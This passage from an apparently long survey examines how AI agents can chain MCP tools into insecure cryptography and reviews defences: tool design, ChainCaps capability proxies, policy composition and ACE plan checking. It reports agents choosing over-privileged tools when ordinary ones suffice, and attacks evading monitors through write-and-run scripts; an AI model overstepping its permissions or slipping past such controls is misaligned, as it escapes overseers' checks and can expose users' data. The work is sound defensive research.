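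Public vulnerability records have a similar emphasis. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started with 119 CVE records that mentioned MCP and kept 24 that actually concerned the protocol and had enough detail. Command injection, other remote code execution and access to forbidden file paths account for 16 of them. One involves a secret written into the code, which MICRYSCOPE would count as misuse under R1, but the paper has no category for weak encryption. It also does not record which flaws need more than one tool.

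The lack of weak-encryption cases is not good evidence that they are rare. People tend to report flaws they can demonstrate, and it is easy to show an attacker's command running on someone else's computer. A badly encrypted file causes no error and looks normal to its owner. If someone later guesses the password, the owner may never find out, let alone trace the problem to a tool a model chose months earlier.

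The 142 servers with confirmed misuse aren't an upper limit either. A server that offers HKDF and a correct AES-GCM tool might break none of MICRYSCOPE's rules and so count as free of misuse, even if a model regularly passed users' passwords to HKDF.

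## Will the model choose the weak combination or notice the problem?

A weak combination of tools does harm only if a model selects it. Nobody appears to have measured how often models do this with cryptographic tools, so the evidence has to come from tests of how they choose between similar tools and what they know about cryptography. Strong models are fairly good at avoiding a bad tool when its description reveals the flaw, but they have little basis for avoiding it otherwise.

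### What the model can see

A model doesn't see a handler's code, so it has to infer what a tool does from the tool's name, description and parameters, and later from its results.

Suppose the description of `derive_key` is "Derives a 16-byte encryption key from a password". The same sentence would accurately describe `secure_derive_key`. If a developer used it for both, the model could tell the tools apart only by the word "secure" in one name. If the server offered only `derive_key`, the model would have nothing to compare it with.

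That description of `derive_key` promises something the code doesn't do, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) would call overclaiming in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. Their detector, which uses a language model to compare descriptions with code, flagged 9.93% of 19,200 tools as inconsistent, and overclaiming was the main problem. Some of these mismatches are accidental, because developers change code and forget to update the description.

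A tool's description can be accurate and still leave out what matters. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (Andersson and Monperrus, 2026) cites crypto-js, a JavaScript library that ran PBKDF2 with a single iteration by default. A developer who relied on that default could truthfully write "uses PBKDF2" in a tool's description, even though the function would barely slow an attacker.

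The result of the first call gives the model a second chance to notice the problem. In the password example, `derive_key` returns "purple kettle Tu", so the model can see that the password was truncated before it goes on to call `encrypt_cbc`. If the handler returned the key in hexadecimal, the model would see "707572706c65206b6574746c65205475", which is harder to recognise but can still be decoded. If `derive_key` used HKDF, the returned key would show no trace of the password.

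### How names, descriptions and order affect the choice

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models everyday requests, such as sending an email, with two, three or five tools that could all do the job. In the main experiment, the tools differed in only one respect at a time, and the researchers rotated their order. They modelled the probability that a model chooses tool *i* as

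Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has one version of the feature being tested and 0 if it has the other. β measures the effect of having the first version, which multiplies the tool's odds of being chosen by e^β. γᵢ measures the effect of the tool's position in the list.

Parameters had the largest effect on which tool models chose. Among the statistically clear effects with three tools, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4. In two-tool tests, renaming an email tool's `to` parameter to `recipient_id` cut the tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number. Renaming it to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. Models were also more likely to choose tools whose descriptions explained the parameters.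 Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 comparisons.

In the password example, both key functions take a single parameter called `password`, so the strongest influence is absent. Their names differ, and because none of the experiment's five tasks was about security, the word "secure" may influence a model more than the wording in the experiment did.

When two tools are otherwise similar, models often choose between them by their order in the list. For one task, all five models chose the first tool in at least 92% of trials when only the server or tool names differed. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found a similar preference in two small OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. *BiasBusters* (2025) describes a benchmark that runs every query five times, rotating the list to cancel this effect. Ordinary applications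 may not do that, so whether a file is protected could depend on which function the developer listed first.

Wang also added praise, such as "world-class", to tool descriptions. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by about 43 percentage points, while a checkable specification raised it only about as much as a single superlative. Stating the salt and iteration count in a description might therefore make a model no more likely to choose the tool than unsupported praise would.

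Praise also led models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, praise raised how often the smaller model chose it from 16% to 51%, and the larger model from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Models may also overlook an iteration count that is too low, since it is a number too, and a user who wants a file encrypted is unlikely to specify how many iterations are enough.

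Explicit requirements help a great deal. When a request included a CC recipient and only one email tool had a field for it, all five models that Li and colleagues tested chose that tool in every valid trial. Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the other results may understate how carefully models compare tools with it on.

### Do models avoid tools that are visibly worse?

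In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted flawed look-alikes among the real tools for 120 tasks. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 made 1.0% of its calls to a look-alike, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Capability matters, but a model's place in its maker's range is a poor guide to how well it avoids look-alikes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro.

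The kind of flaw made a large difference. The six larger models called a look-alike in 2.1% of tasks when its description revealed that it returned old data, 9.4% when the description omitted a login requirement, and 21.6% when the description exaggerated the tool's powers with phrases such as "research-grade". The login case most resembles `derive_key`, because the description leaves out the problem. But the login tool returned an error, which gave the model a reason to try something else, whereas `derive_key` returns a key.

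*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models choose a safe tool over an unsafe one. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs. To change an employee's manager, for instance, a model could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. All six tools can finish the job, but each ordinary one fails the first time with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used an unnecessarily powerful tool, before trying all the ordinary ones, in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

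*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with eight models, then labelled each tool description with the tool's level of power. The table gives the results for the five larger models.

| Model | Powerful tool used too early, no labels | With labels | Task finished without a powerful tool, no labels | With labels |
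|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 14.7% |

Labels showing a tool's typical response time produced no such improvement, so the models were responding to the information about power, not just to extra text. This supports the view that some bad choices come from missing information. However, the right-hand columns show that even with power labels, most models tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool raised the safe completion rate of Qwen3.5-397B to 51.1%.

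Temporary errors caused much of the models' use of powerful tools. When Parkinson and colleagues removed these errors, two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. Similarly, if a deliberately slow key derivation function timed out during encryption, a model might switch to the fast one.

No published experiment appears to have given a model both a secure and an insecure cryptographic tool for the same job. Such an experiment would give models ordinary requests, such as encrypting a file with a password, and count how often they chose the weak tool, warned the user or stopped. Repeating each request with the tools described and ordered differently would show how much the choice depended on the model's knowledge, the information it had or chance.

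### How much the choice varies between runs

Before Wu and colleagues refined their prompts, agents followed the intended chain in 27.05% of cases, so a model often departs from a sequence that looks plausible. The figure doesn't show how much of this is random, because an agent that always followed about a quarter of the chains and never followed the others would score about the same.

Results also differ between studies. Yang and colleagues recorded a rate of 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Parkinson and colleagues recorded 12.9% for the same model on the same scenarios. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the figures were 31.8% and 18.6%. The two teams ordered the tools differently and ran the models differently, which may explain the gaps. Applications also differ in these ways, so their rates may vary too.

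A rare bad choice is easy to miss. If a model takes the weak route in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, a developer who tries the request five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it.

### What models know about cryptography

Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder to write encryption programs in Rust. They tested two authenticated ciphers and four styles of prompt, collecting ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt style, 240 in all. Only 56 compiled, and the researchers checked these with CodeQL and their own detector for cryptographic mistakes.

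Their detector flagged 32 of the 56 programs, or 57%. All 32 handled errors in a way that could crash the program if encryption or decryption failed, but only two of the 56 had critical flaws. One contained a fixed key, and the other reused a *nonce*, a value that must be new for every message. CodeQL found neither flaw, and its only two warnings were false alarms.

One prompt style asked the models to explain the cipher's most critical security requirement, and how to generate keys and nonces, before writing any code. Only 4 of the 60 resulting programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 for a plain request. Most of the failures called library functions that don't exist. The program that reused a nonce was one of the four that compiled, so asking about the rule first did not guarantee the code would follow it.

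These models are older, and the prompts named the cipher but never mentioned a password. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) reports that 36.6% of the 1,019 valid Java programs written by a newer model, GPT-5.5, contained at least one detected misuse of a security library. The model made no detected mistakes with digital signatures, but key derivation, the step that goes wrong in the password example, remained one of its weak areas.

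Models do better at finding mistakes in code they are shown. *Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) found that GPT-4o-mini missed only 3 of 144 misuses in one benchmark, while CryptoGuard, a conventional detector, missed 24. In another benchmark, GPT-4o-mini caught every misuse but also flagged many sound programs. More recent detectors, such as the one built by Cho and colleagues, also give the model rules and traced values. *CryptoScope* (2025, unrelated to the similarly named tool from Moffie and colleagues) used language models to find nine undisclosed vulnerabilities in real projects.

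A model working as a detector is given code and asked whether it is safe. To catch the flaw, it only has to recognise that cutting a password to 16 bytes is bad practice. As an orchestrator, the same model is given a request to encrypt a file and a one-sentence description of each tool. It would have to suspect that one of the tools cuts the password, without anyone asking it to look. A high score as a detector therefore doesn't predict how often a model would avoid `derive_key`.

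### Would a stronger model do better?

It is reasonable to expect some improvement, because stronger models in these tests were generally better at avoiding flaws they could see, and a capable model can find out more. It could notice that the returned key is the start of the password. It could also call the function twice with the same made-up password, since identical keys would suggest that no random salt is used. With access to the server's files, it could read the code.

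The opposing argument is that the model may not have enough information to notice the problem. If two tools have equivalent names, identical descriptions and the same parameters, the model can't tell which is sound before its first call. If their order is random, even a perfect cryptographer would pick the weak one half the time. Further calls can reveal truncation or a missing salt, but would not easily show whether a tool uses HKDF or PBKDF2.

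Each argument is right about some servers. A model that knows HKDF is unsuitable for passwords can object to being given one if the tool's description includes the word "HKDF", but that knowledge is of little use if the description is only "derives a secure key". The evidence for improvement comes mostly from tools with revealing descriptions, so we can't assume the same models would do as well with vague ones.

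The selection experiments also always included a suitable tool. A server that offers only `derive_key` and `encrypt_cbc` would instead test whether the model is willing to leave the job unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed some of that caution in the tests by Parkinson and colleagues, where it often stopped and reported the failure after the ordinary tools had each failed once, instead of using a more powerful tool. But without labels or extra instructions, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, and a user who wants a file encrypted may not tolerate such a low completion rate for long.

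## How can tool authors rule out the weak combination?

The file-encryption server's author can change the tools to make the weak combination impossible, rather than rely on the model to choose well. The author could offer one tool that does the whole job, replace keys with references that only the server can turn back into keys, refuse keys of unknown origin, or remove `derive_key`. Each change fixes different defects.

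| Defect | One tool for the whole task | Key references | Refusing unknown keys | Removing `derive_key` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is the start of the password | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, unless the model shortens the password itself |
| No salt, and guesses are fast | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, with the same exception |
| The key appears in the conversation | Fixed | Fixed | Remains | Remains |
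| The server discards the salt and IV | Fixed | Fixed for the salt only | Remains | Remains |
| Nothing detects tampering | Fixed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The password is easy to guess | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The entries for key references and for refusing unknown keys assume that the server's only approved way to turn a password into a key is a slow KDF with a fresh salt.

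### One tool for the whole task

Suppose the server offers a tool called `encrypt_file`, which takes a file and a password and has no other parameters. Its handler does the following:

1. It generates a random salt and runs a slow KDF, such as Argon2id, on the salt and the whole password.
2. It encrypts the file with the resulting key, using AES-GCM and a fresh nonce.
3. It saves the salt, the KDF settings, the nonce, the encrypted data and the authentication tag together in one file.

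A matching `decrypt_file` tool reads the salt and settings, derives the same key and rejects the file if the tag doesn't match. Because each file includes its own settings, the author can later raise the KDF's work factor without locking users out of older files.

The key never leaves the handler, so the model can't shorten or replace it. The code is also easier to check because the KDF and the cipher are in the same function, so an ordinary misuse detector can trace the key from one to the other.

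`encrypt_file` has no other parameters because letting its caller choose the mode or the number of iterations would again leave the model to make decisions that the tool author could have made once.

The password still passes through the conversation, so it could end up in a log. Model Context Protocol also warns developers not to have password parameters copied into HTTP headers, where network intermediaries can read them. Asking the user for the password directly is safer. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, a server can respond to a tool call by requesting more input. The protocol's accepted proposals include a URL mode for these requests, in which the user enters sensitive information on a web page instead of in the chat.

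Files raise a similar problem, since a model is a poor way to copy a large PDF. A draft Model Context Protocol extension, described in November 2026, lets a server mark an argument as a file for the client to fill in. A large file can then reach its destination without passing through the model. The maintainers hoped to finalise the extension by the end of the year. If the encryption server is remote, though, its operator receives both the file and the password, so an encryption tool is better run on the user's own computer.

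### Keys that the model can't write

Some servers need separate tools for making and using keys. They can still keep the keys away from the model by giving it references to them, just as a shopping server gives it a basket's identifier.

In this design, `create_key` takes a password, derives a key, stores it on the server and returns a random name for it. `encrypt_file` takes that name and looks up the key. If the model passes "purple kettle Tu", the call fails because the server has no key with that name. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same arrangement for databases. A query without a valid connection identifier fails, and the error message includes an instruction to call `connect_database` first.

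References also preserve the kind of guarantee that CrySL loses when a key leaves the program as text. The key stays on the server, which can record how the key was made and check that record before each use. This would also catch a password passed to HKDF, because the HKDF tool would accept only references to random secrets, and a password typed by a user has no such reference.

Passing a reference instead of the key also makes copying mistakes less dangerous. Alexander acknowledges that a model may get a reference slightly wrong, although current models copy them reliably. A wrong reference produces an error, whereas encryption still succeeds if the model miscopies one character of an actual key, and the user later finds that the right key doesn't open the file.

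A reference must be hard to guess, and knowing one shouldn't be enough to use it. On servers with logins, Alexander recommends checking on every call that the caller may use the reference, because references end up in chat logs and in instructions to other agents. A server without logins can't check this, so it should use at least 128 random bits and make the reference expire. (One suggested format, UUIDv4, contains only 122 random bits, but nobody will guess those either.)

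The main drawback is that the server now has to store secrets. Agentic AI Foundation warns that explicit references move state into a security-sensitive store. This is a bigger problem for large services. According to Model Context Protocol, the July revision was meant to let any copy of a server handle any request without shared storage, but every copy would need access to the stored keys.

Expiry also works differently for keys than for shopping baskets. The MCP guidance suggests returning an error when a reference has expired, so that the model knows to create a new one. Replacing a basket is a minor inconvenience, but a new random key can't open an old file. If the key came from a password, the server can safely delete it as long as the salt and settings are stored with the encrypted file. If the key is random, the server has to keep it for as long as anyone needs the file.

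### Refusing unknown keys and removing weak helpers

Some encryption tools have to accept keys as text, perhaps because another program needs the same key. The text doesn't show where a key came from, so the server's key-making tool could return each key with a short authentication code, computed with a secret that only the server knows. `encrypt_file` would recompute the code and refuse any key without a valid one. The model could still read the key, but it couldn't get `encrypt_file` to accept half a password as a key.

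This check also rejects good keys from elsewhere, such as a company's own key-management system. An author could add an import tool that requires the caller to state how the key was made, but the server would have to trust the answer. A model that mistook `derive_key` for a proper KDF would wrongly report that the key came from one.

A failed call can push a model towards a riskier tool, as it did in the tests by Parkinson and colleagues, so the wording of the error message matters. A message that reads only "invalid key" could lead a model to use a less strict encryption tool on another server. A better message would name the tool that makes acceptable keys. This fits the MCP specification, which advises clients to pass such errors to the model so that it can correct its call.

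The simplest change is to stop offering `derive_key` as a tool. An author who needs truncation for another purpose can keep the function in the code but leave it off the server's tool list. But if `encrypt_cbc` still accepts any 16 bytes, the model can truncate the password on its own, so removal works best alongside one of the other changes.

When some users depend on a weak or low-level tool, the author can restrict who has access to it. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to list different tools depending on the caller's permissions. The server could list raw AES for a developer who needs it and only `encrypt_file` for an ordinary user's model.

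### What misuse-resistant libraries contribute

Cryptographers have faced the same design problem with human programmers. Madden's *Practical cryptography with Tink* contrasts older libraries, which offer many algorithms and assume an expert user, with newer ones such as Tink and libsodium. Google's *Introducing the Tink cryptographic software library* (2018) describes Tink as meant to be secure, easy to use correctly and harder to misuse, with common operations taking only a few lines of code.

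In an example from Madden, one call encrypts a small file and also authenticates its name. If an attacker swaps two encrypted files, decryption fails because the names no longer match. `encrypt_cbc` would not detect the swap, or even a change to a file's contents.

The best evidence that simpler interfaces help comes from an experiment with people, *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017), which gave 256 Python developers common encryption tasks and assigned each of them one of five libraries. Libraries designed for simplicity improved security by offering fewer unsafe settings. But simplicity wasn't enough, because developers struggled when a library had poor documentation, no code examples or no help with storing keys. In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, the developer wrongly believed it was secure.

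That experiment tested people writing programs, so it can't show how much a simpler set of tools would reduce a model's mistakes. But the explanation should carry over, because a model can't choose an unsafe setting that doesn't exist. The trouble with key storage is also a reason to build storage into the tools instead of leaving the model to store the key.

A good library can lose much of its protection if an author turns its functions into separate tools. libsodium's standard function for encrypting with a secret key includes an integrity check, so it avoids the problem with CBC. But it accepts any 32 bytes as a key, and libsodium's fast general-purpose hash function returns 32 bytes by default. If a server offered both as tools, a model could hash a password and use the result as a key, and an attacker could again test guesses quickly. libsodium includes Argon2id for passwords, but it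 would help only if the model chose it.

Tink goes further by controlling the keys themselves. According to its documentation, programmers work with a `KeysetHandle`, an object that wraps one or more keys, and each set of keys can serve only one kind of operation. Tink also lets an organisation restrict which parts of its code can create these objects. Google's *Programmatically Export Key Material* explains that code needs a special access token to read the secret keys, which makes such access easier to monitor.

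Google gives an example of a key leaving this system. A company exports a signing key to a business partner, whose software assumes a different hash function from the one set for that key, so Tink can't verify the partner's signatures. Both programs work as designed, but the raw key doesn't specify the hash function. A key that passes through a conversation as text loses the same kind of information.

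In Java, the compiler rejects a program that passes ordinary text where Tink expects a `KeysetHandle`. MCP has no equivalent type, so a server that adopts this design must look up every reference itself.

### What an MCP server can declare about its tools

An *input schema* can describe the form of an argument but not its origin. The July revision of MCP allows any keyword from the 2020 edition of JSON Schema, the standard that MCP uses to describe data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool author can therefore require a string of a certain length, or one that begins with `key_`, but no standard keyword can require that the value come from a suitable KDF.

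An *output schema* describes a tool's result. If a tool has one, the server must follow it and the client should check the result against it. The schema for `secure_derive_key` could require a field naming the KDF alongside the key. But when the model copies only the key into its next call, the next tool doesn't receive that field.

MCP also has *annotations*, which are labels for a tool's behaviour. Four of them indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no labels, clients are supposed to assume the riskier answer to each of these questions.

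These labels don't distinguish the two routes in the password example. `derive_key`, `secure_derive_key` and `encrypt_cbc` all return a value without changing anything, so an honest author would mark all three as read-only and closed to outside systems. The same post suggests that a client might skip the confirmation step for read-only tools from a trusted server, so accurate labels could remove a chance for the user to notice that the key is the start of the password.

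Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use an annotation knowing it might be false. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let clients decide how much weight to give it. The Model Context Protocol post says that annotations don't enforce anything, and that one tool's annotations can't show how risky it becomes when combined with others.

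An author can write "use only keys from `create_key`" in a tool's description, and the model may follow it. A server can also attach custom metadata, but an off-the-shelf client won't act on a field it doesn't recognise. The draft file extension comes closest to specifying where an argument's value should come from, because it marks file arguments that the client should supply instead of the model, but it doesn't cover keys.

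The March post lists five proposals for richer labels, including ones for secrets and for the sensitivity of data. Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, which runs to October 2026, includes none of them. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, and under the new release schedule, proposals normally have to be final two and a half months before a release.

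### What safer tools cost, and where they stop helping

Tools that do a whole task are less flexible. Suppose users need three ways of obtaining a key (from a password, from a company's key store and from a recipient's public key) and four file formats. An author could cover these with seven small tools, but would need twelve whole-task tools, one for each combination. A single tool with settings for the key source and format would avoid the extra tools, but would leave more choices to the model. Key references are a reasonable compromise, because any approved key can work with any suitable format.

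Tool authors also can't foresee what other servers offer. If a user connects a strict encryption server and a permissive one to the same application, the model may use the permissive one. The strict server can reject keys from the permissive server, but it can't stop the model from using the permissive server for the entire job. An agent that can run code could also write its own encryption and bypass both.

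### Who should fix a combined flaw?

MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. MITRE uses the term *chain* for a weakness that creates the conditions for another. For example, an arithmetic error can make a program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of that memory.

The password example fits this pattern, because the weak key from `derive_key` leads to weak encryption. The version with HKDF and AES-GCM fits less well, because neither function contains a weakness that starts the chain. In an ordinary program, the flaw would be the line that passes a password to HKDF, and whoever wrote that line would fix it. Here, a model makes that call in response to a single request, so there is no line of code to correct.

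OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, has a category for tool misuse that includes agents that stay within their permissions but use legitimate tools in unsafe ways. The password example fits this category, but the usual controls are less suited to it. Limiting a tool's privileges wouldn't help because `encrypt_cbc` needs no special privileges, and few applications would require extra approval to encrypt a file.

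When both tools are on one server, their author is in the best position to prevent the weak combination, because they can change either tool and test the two together. The browser vendor that first called a reported chain out of scope later fixed it by changing a single tool. But relying on every author to do this would be unwise. Yan and colleagues point out that MCP encourages developers to publish quickly, often with more attention to making tools work than to cryptography.

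Marketplaces and companies that run servers can provide a second check. Zha and colleagues suggest that they scan each server for dangerous chains when they first list or install it, and again after updates. SCAN-MCP wouldn't flag a weak key, but a marketplace could run a simpler check for encryption tools that accept a key as plain text. That check would also flag many sound tools, so it would be better used to prompt a review than to reject a server.

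Tool authors and marketplaces don't know which servers a particular user will connect, but the application developer can see the whole set of tools and decide which ones the model may use. For file encryption, the developer could supply one well-reviewed tool and hide the alternatives from the model, without waiting for other authors to fix theirs.

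## What can be checked while the workflow is being built and run?

Anyone running a check before release has to guess which tools a model will combine. Once a request arrives, software in or near the host can inspect the calls the model chooses and stop one before it runs. Several research groups published such checks in 2025 and 2026. Most of their rules govern where data may go, for example that salary figures may not leave the company. The password example breaks no such rule, because the weak key goes to the same place a strong key would. Stopping it requires a rule about what produced the key. The papers are about leaks and attacks, so the judgements below on whether each system would stop the weak key are inferences from its published rules.

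### Permissions that can only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that inspects every call between the model's application and its MCP servers. The proxy gives each value a *budget*, the set of destinations the value may still reach, such as the user's screen, a certain folder or a certain web address. An operator sets the starting budget for each data source. The operator also needs a *manifest* for each tool, a machine-readable statement of what the tool may do and which permissions its output may keep.

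When a tool *t* turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the proxy calculates the new budget as

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

B(x) is the budget of x, Pass(t) is the set of permissions that the output of tool t may keep, and ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common.

Suppose a user asks a language model for a report comparing their company's salaries with industry figures. The model reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches the industry figures from the web, summarises both and tries to email the summary to a mailing list.

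| Value | May appear on the user's screen | May leave by email |
|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | No |
| Industry figures from the web | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | No |

The model had permission to read the spreadsheet and to send email, so checking each tool separately would allow every call. ChainCaps lets the user see the summary but blocks the email, because the summary inherits the spreadsheet's restriction.

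The rule guarantees that if ChainCaps allows a call without a special exemption, every source that contributed to the call's arguments had permission from the start to reach the call's destination. This follows from the formula, because an intersection can remove permissions but never add them, however many tools the data passes through. The guarantee assumes that the manifests are correct and that the proxy can track the data as it moves.

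The second assumption is a problem when a model paraphrases data, because the proxy can't trace which parts of the conversation influenced a new sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole conversation and shrinks it whenever restricted data enters. After the model reads the salaries, even an unrelated email may inherit their restriction. In a set of difficult but harmless scenarios, this kind of caution produced false alarms 45% of the time. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced that rate to 20%.

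### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, 56 with an attack and 26 without, and ran each task three times. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.8% with it. With ChainCaps, the models still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks, and its proxy added about a seventh of a millisecond to a typical call.

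The tasks focus on unsafe combinations by design, so the first range is weak evidence of how often ordinary work goes wrong. The remaining failures came mostly from actions the proxy can't fully monitor, such as writing a script and running it later, as in the write-and-run chain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stopping these cases would require checks in the operating system or on the network.

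The results also depended heavily on who wrote the manifests.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The middle and bottom figures for attacks match blocking 10 and 3 out of 11, respectively, so the test may have been small, but the gap is still large enough to matter. Naive manifests let most attacks through and also stopped half of the legitimate work.

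### Why a shrinking budget suits secrets better than keys

Budgets in ChainCaps only shrink, so no tool can add a permission that the data started without. An operator could try to extend ChainCaps to the password example by adding a destination called "use as an encryption key". But if the password started without this permission, ChainCaps would reject the key from `secure_derive_key` as well as the one from `derive_key`.

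If the password starts with the permission, the operator can write a manifest that removes it from the output of `derive_key` and keeps it for the output of `secure_derive_key`. That would block the weak route and allow the better one. But someone must first recognise that `derive_key` is unsafe, and removing the tool would then be simpler. The password would still count as an acceptable key, so the model could cut it to 16 bytes and pass the result directly to `encrypt_cbc`.

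A good key derivation function (KDF) makes a value fit for a purpose it wasn't fit for before, which the intersection rule is meant to prevent. But ChainCaps allows exceptions through signed tokens, each permitting one particular call using data with a particular history. An operator could have a token issued whenever a sound KDF has produced the key. The protection would then come almost entirely from whatever decides to issue the token, rather than from the budgets.

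### Merging policies before a session starts

In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) propose the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, a system that begins its checks before the model calls any tool. Each tool has a policy that records, among other things, how sensitive its data may be (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether it sends data outside the organisation and which parts of the network it may run in.

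Before a session starts, the system merges the policies of all requested tools and keeps the strictest value of each setting. For example, the whole session counts as confidential if any tool handles confidential data, and a ban on sending data outside covers every tool even if only one tool requires it. Adding a tool can therefore tighten the merged policy but never loosen it.

The merging has to consider all the tools together, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair has a zone in common, but no zone suits all three. Methods such as SCAN-MCP, which build longer chains from judgements about pairs, could miss this kind of conflict.

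The system has two modes. In *clearance mode*, the default, it rejects a combination if any tool's level is below that of the most sensitive tool. In *taint mode*, it allows combinations of tools with different levels but keeps confidential data away from tools that send data outside. Schneider and colleagues applied both modes to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies.

| Combinations | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
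|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages measure how restrictive the system is. Schneider and colleagues listed every possible combination and counted the rejections without testing any attacks, so a system that rejected everything would score 100%. They point out that the rates reflect how the catalogue's policies happen to be spread over the four levels. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed only because the two policies had different levels.

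The catalogue labels a coding assistant's file reader confidential and its to-do list internal, so clearance mode wouldn't let the assistant use both in one session. Taint mode would allow that pair, but neither mode would let the assistant read local files and search the web in the same session, because web search sends data outside. That combination could leak a private file, but it is also how a coding assistant would look up an unfamiliar error message.

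Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a blocked task can be fixed afterwards but a leak can't. They also suggest splitting long workflows into shorter ones and approving each separately. Such strictness may be reasonable for a bank, but the paper doesn't measure how much useful work the assistant could still do under it.

Once the session is running, a second phase tracks the sensitivity of the data the model actually opens. The session's sensitivity level rises to match the most sensitive item opened so far and never falls. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant reads public documents, queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The query succeeds, but the system blocks the upload and ends the session. Schneider and colleagues demonstrate this phase with three such scenarios, so there are no success rates for it.

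The weak key would very probably pass both phases, because `derive_key` and `encrypt_cbc` would have the same sensitivity level and neither sends anything outside. The catalogue includes NIST's control for cryptographic protection (SC-13), but only as a label on the policies for a VPN and for cloud uploads. The merging procedure compares how strictly each policy applies that label, without checking any key or algorithm.

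### Checking a plan before it runs

The two systems above let the model choose its calls one at a time. Another approach makes the model commit to a complete plan, which software can examine before any tool runs. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, divide the work into four steps:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen the installed tools, so it invents the functions it needs, such as `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer`.
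2. A second model matches each invented function to installed tools, using their descriptions.
3. Static analysis follows the data through the plan and rejects any flow that breaks the user's rules.
4. The system runs the approved plan, with each tool in its own isolated container.

In the paper's example of a rejected plan, one line loads the user's bank details and the next puts them in an email. The bank details are labelled "financial", but the email tool is cleared only for "personal" data. The analysis finds the mismatch without sending anything.

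Because the plan is complete before any tool returns a result, instructions hidden in a web page or document can't add a new tool to it. ACE prevented all 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, but this protection made it less useful. Even with the best pair of models, it selected and ran the right tools in only 75.2% of cases. Most failures occurred because the second step didn't match the plan to the correct tool.

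ACE would handle the password example badly. A sensible plan would derive a key from the password in one step and encrypt the file in another. `derive_key` and `secure_derive_key` both fit the first step, and the data-flow rules treat them alike. When several tools fit, ACE chooses the plan that needs the fewest privileges, such as access to files or the network. Neither function needs any, so ACE would pick between them at random, and the user would have about an even chance of getting the weak key.

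ACE also never passes a tool's output to a model. This protects against hidden instructions, but it also prevents any model from detecting that "purple kettle Tu" is the start of the password.

### Describing what a tool does to the outside world

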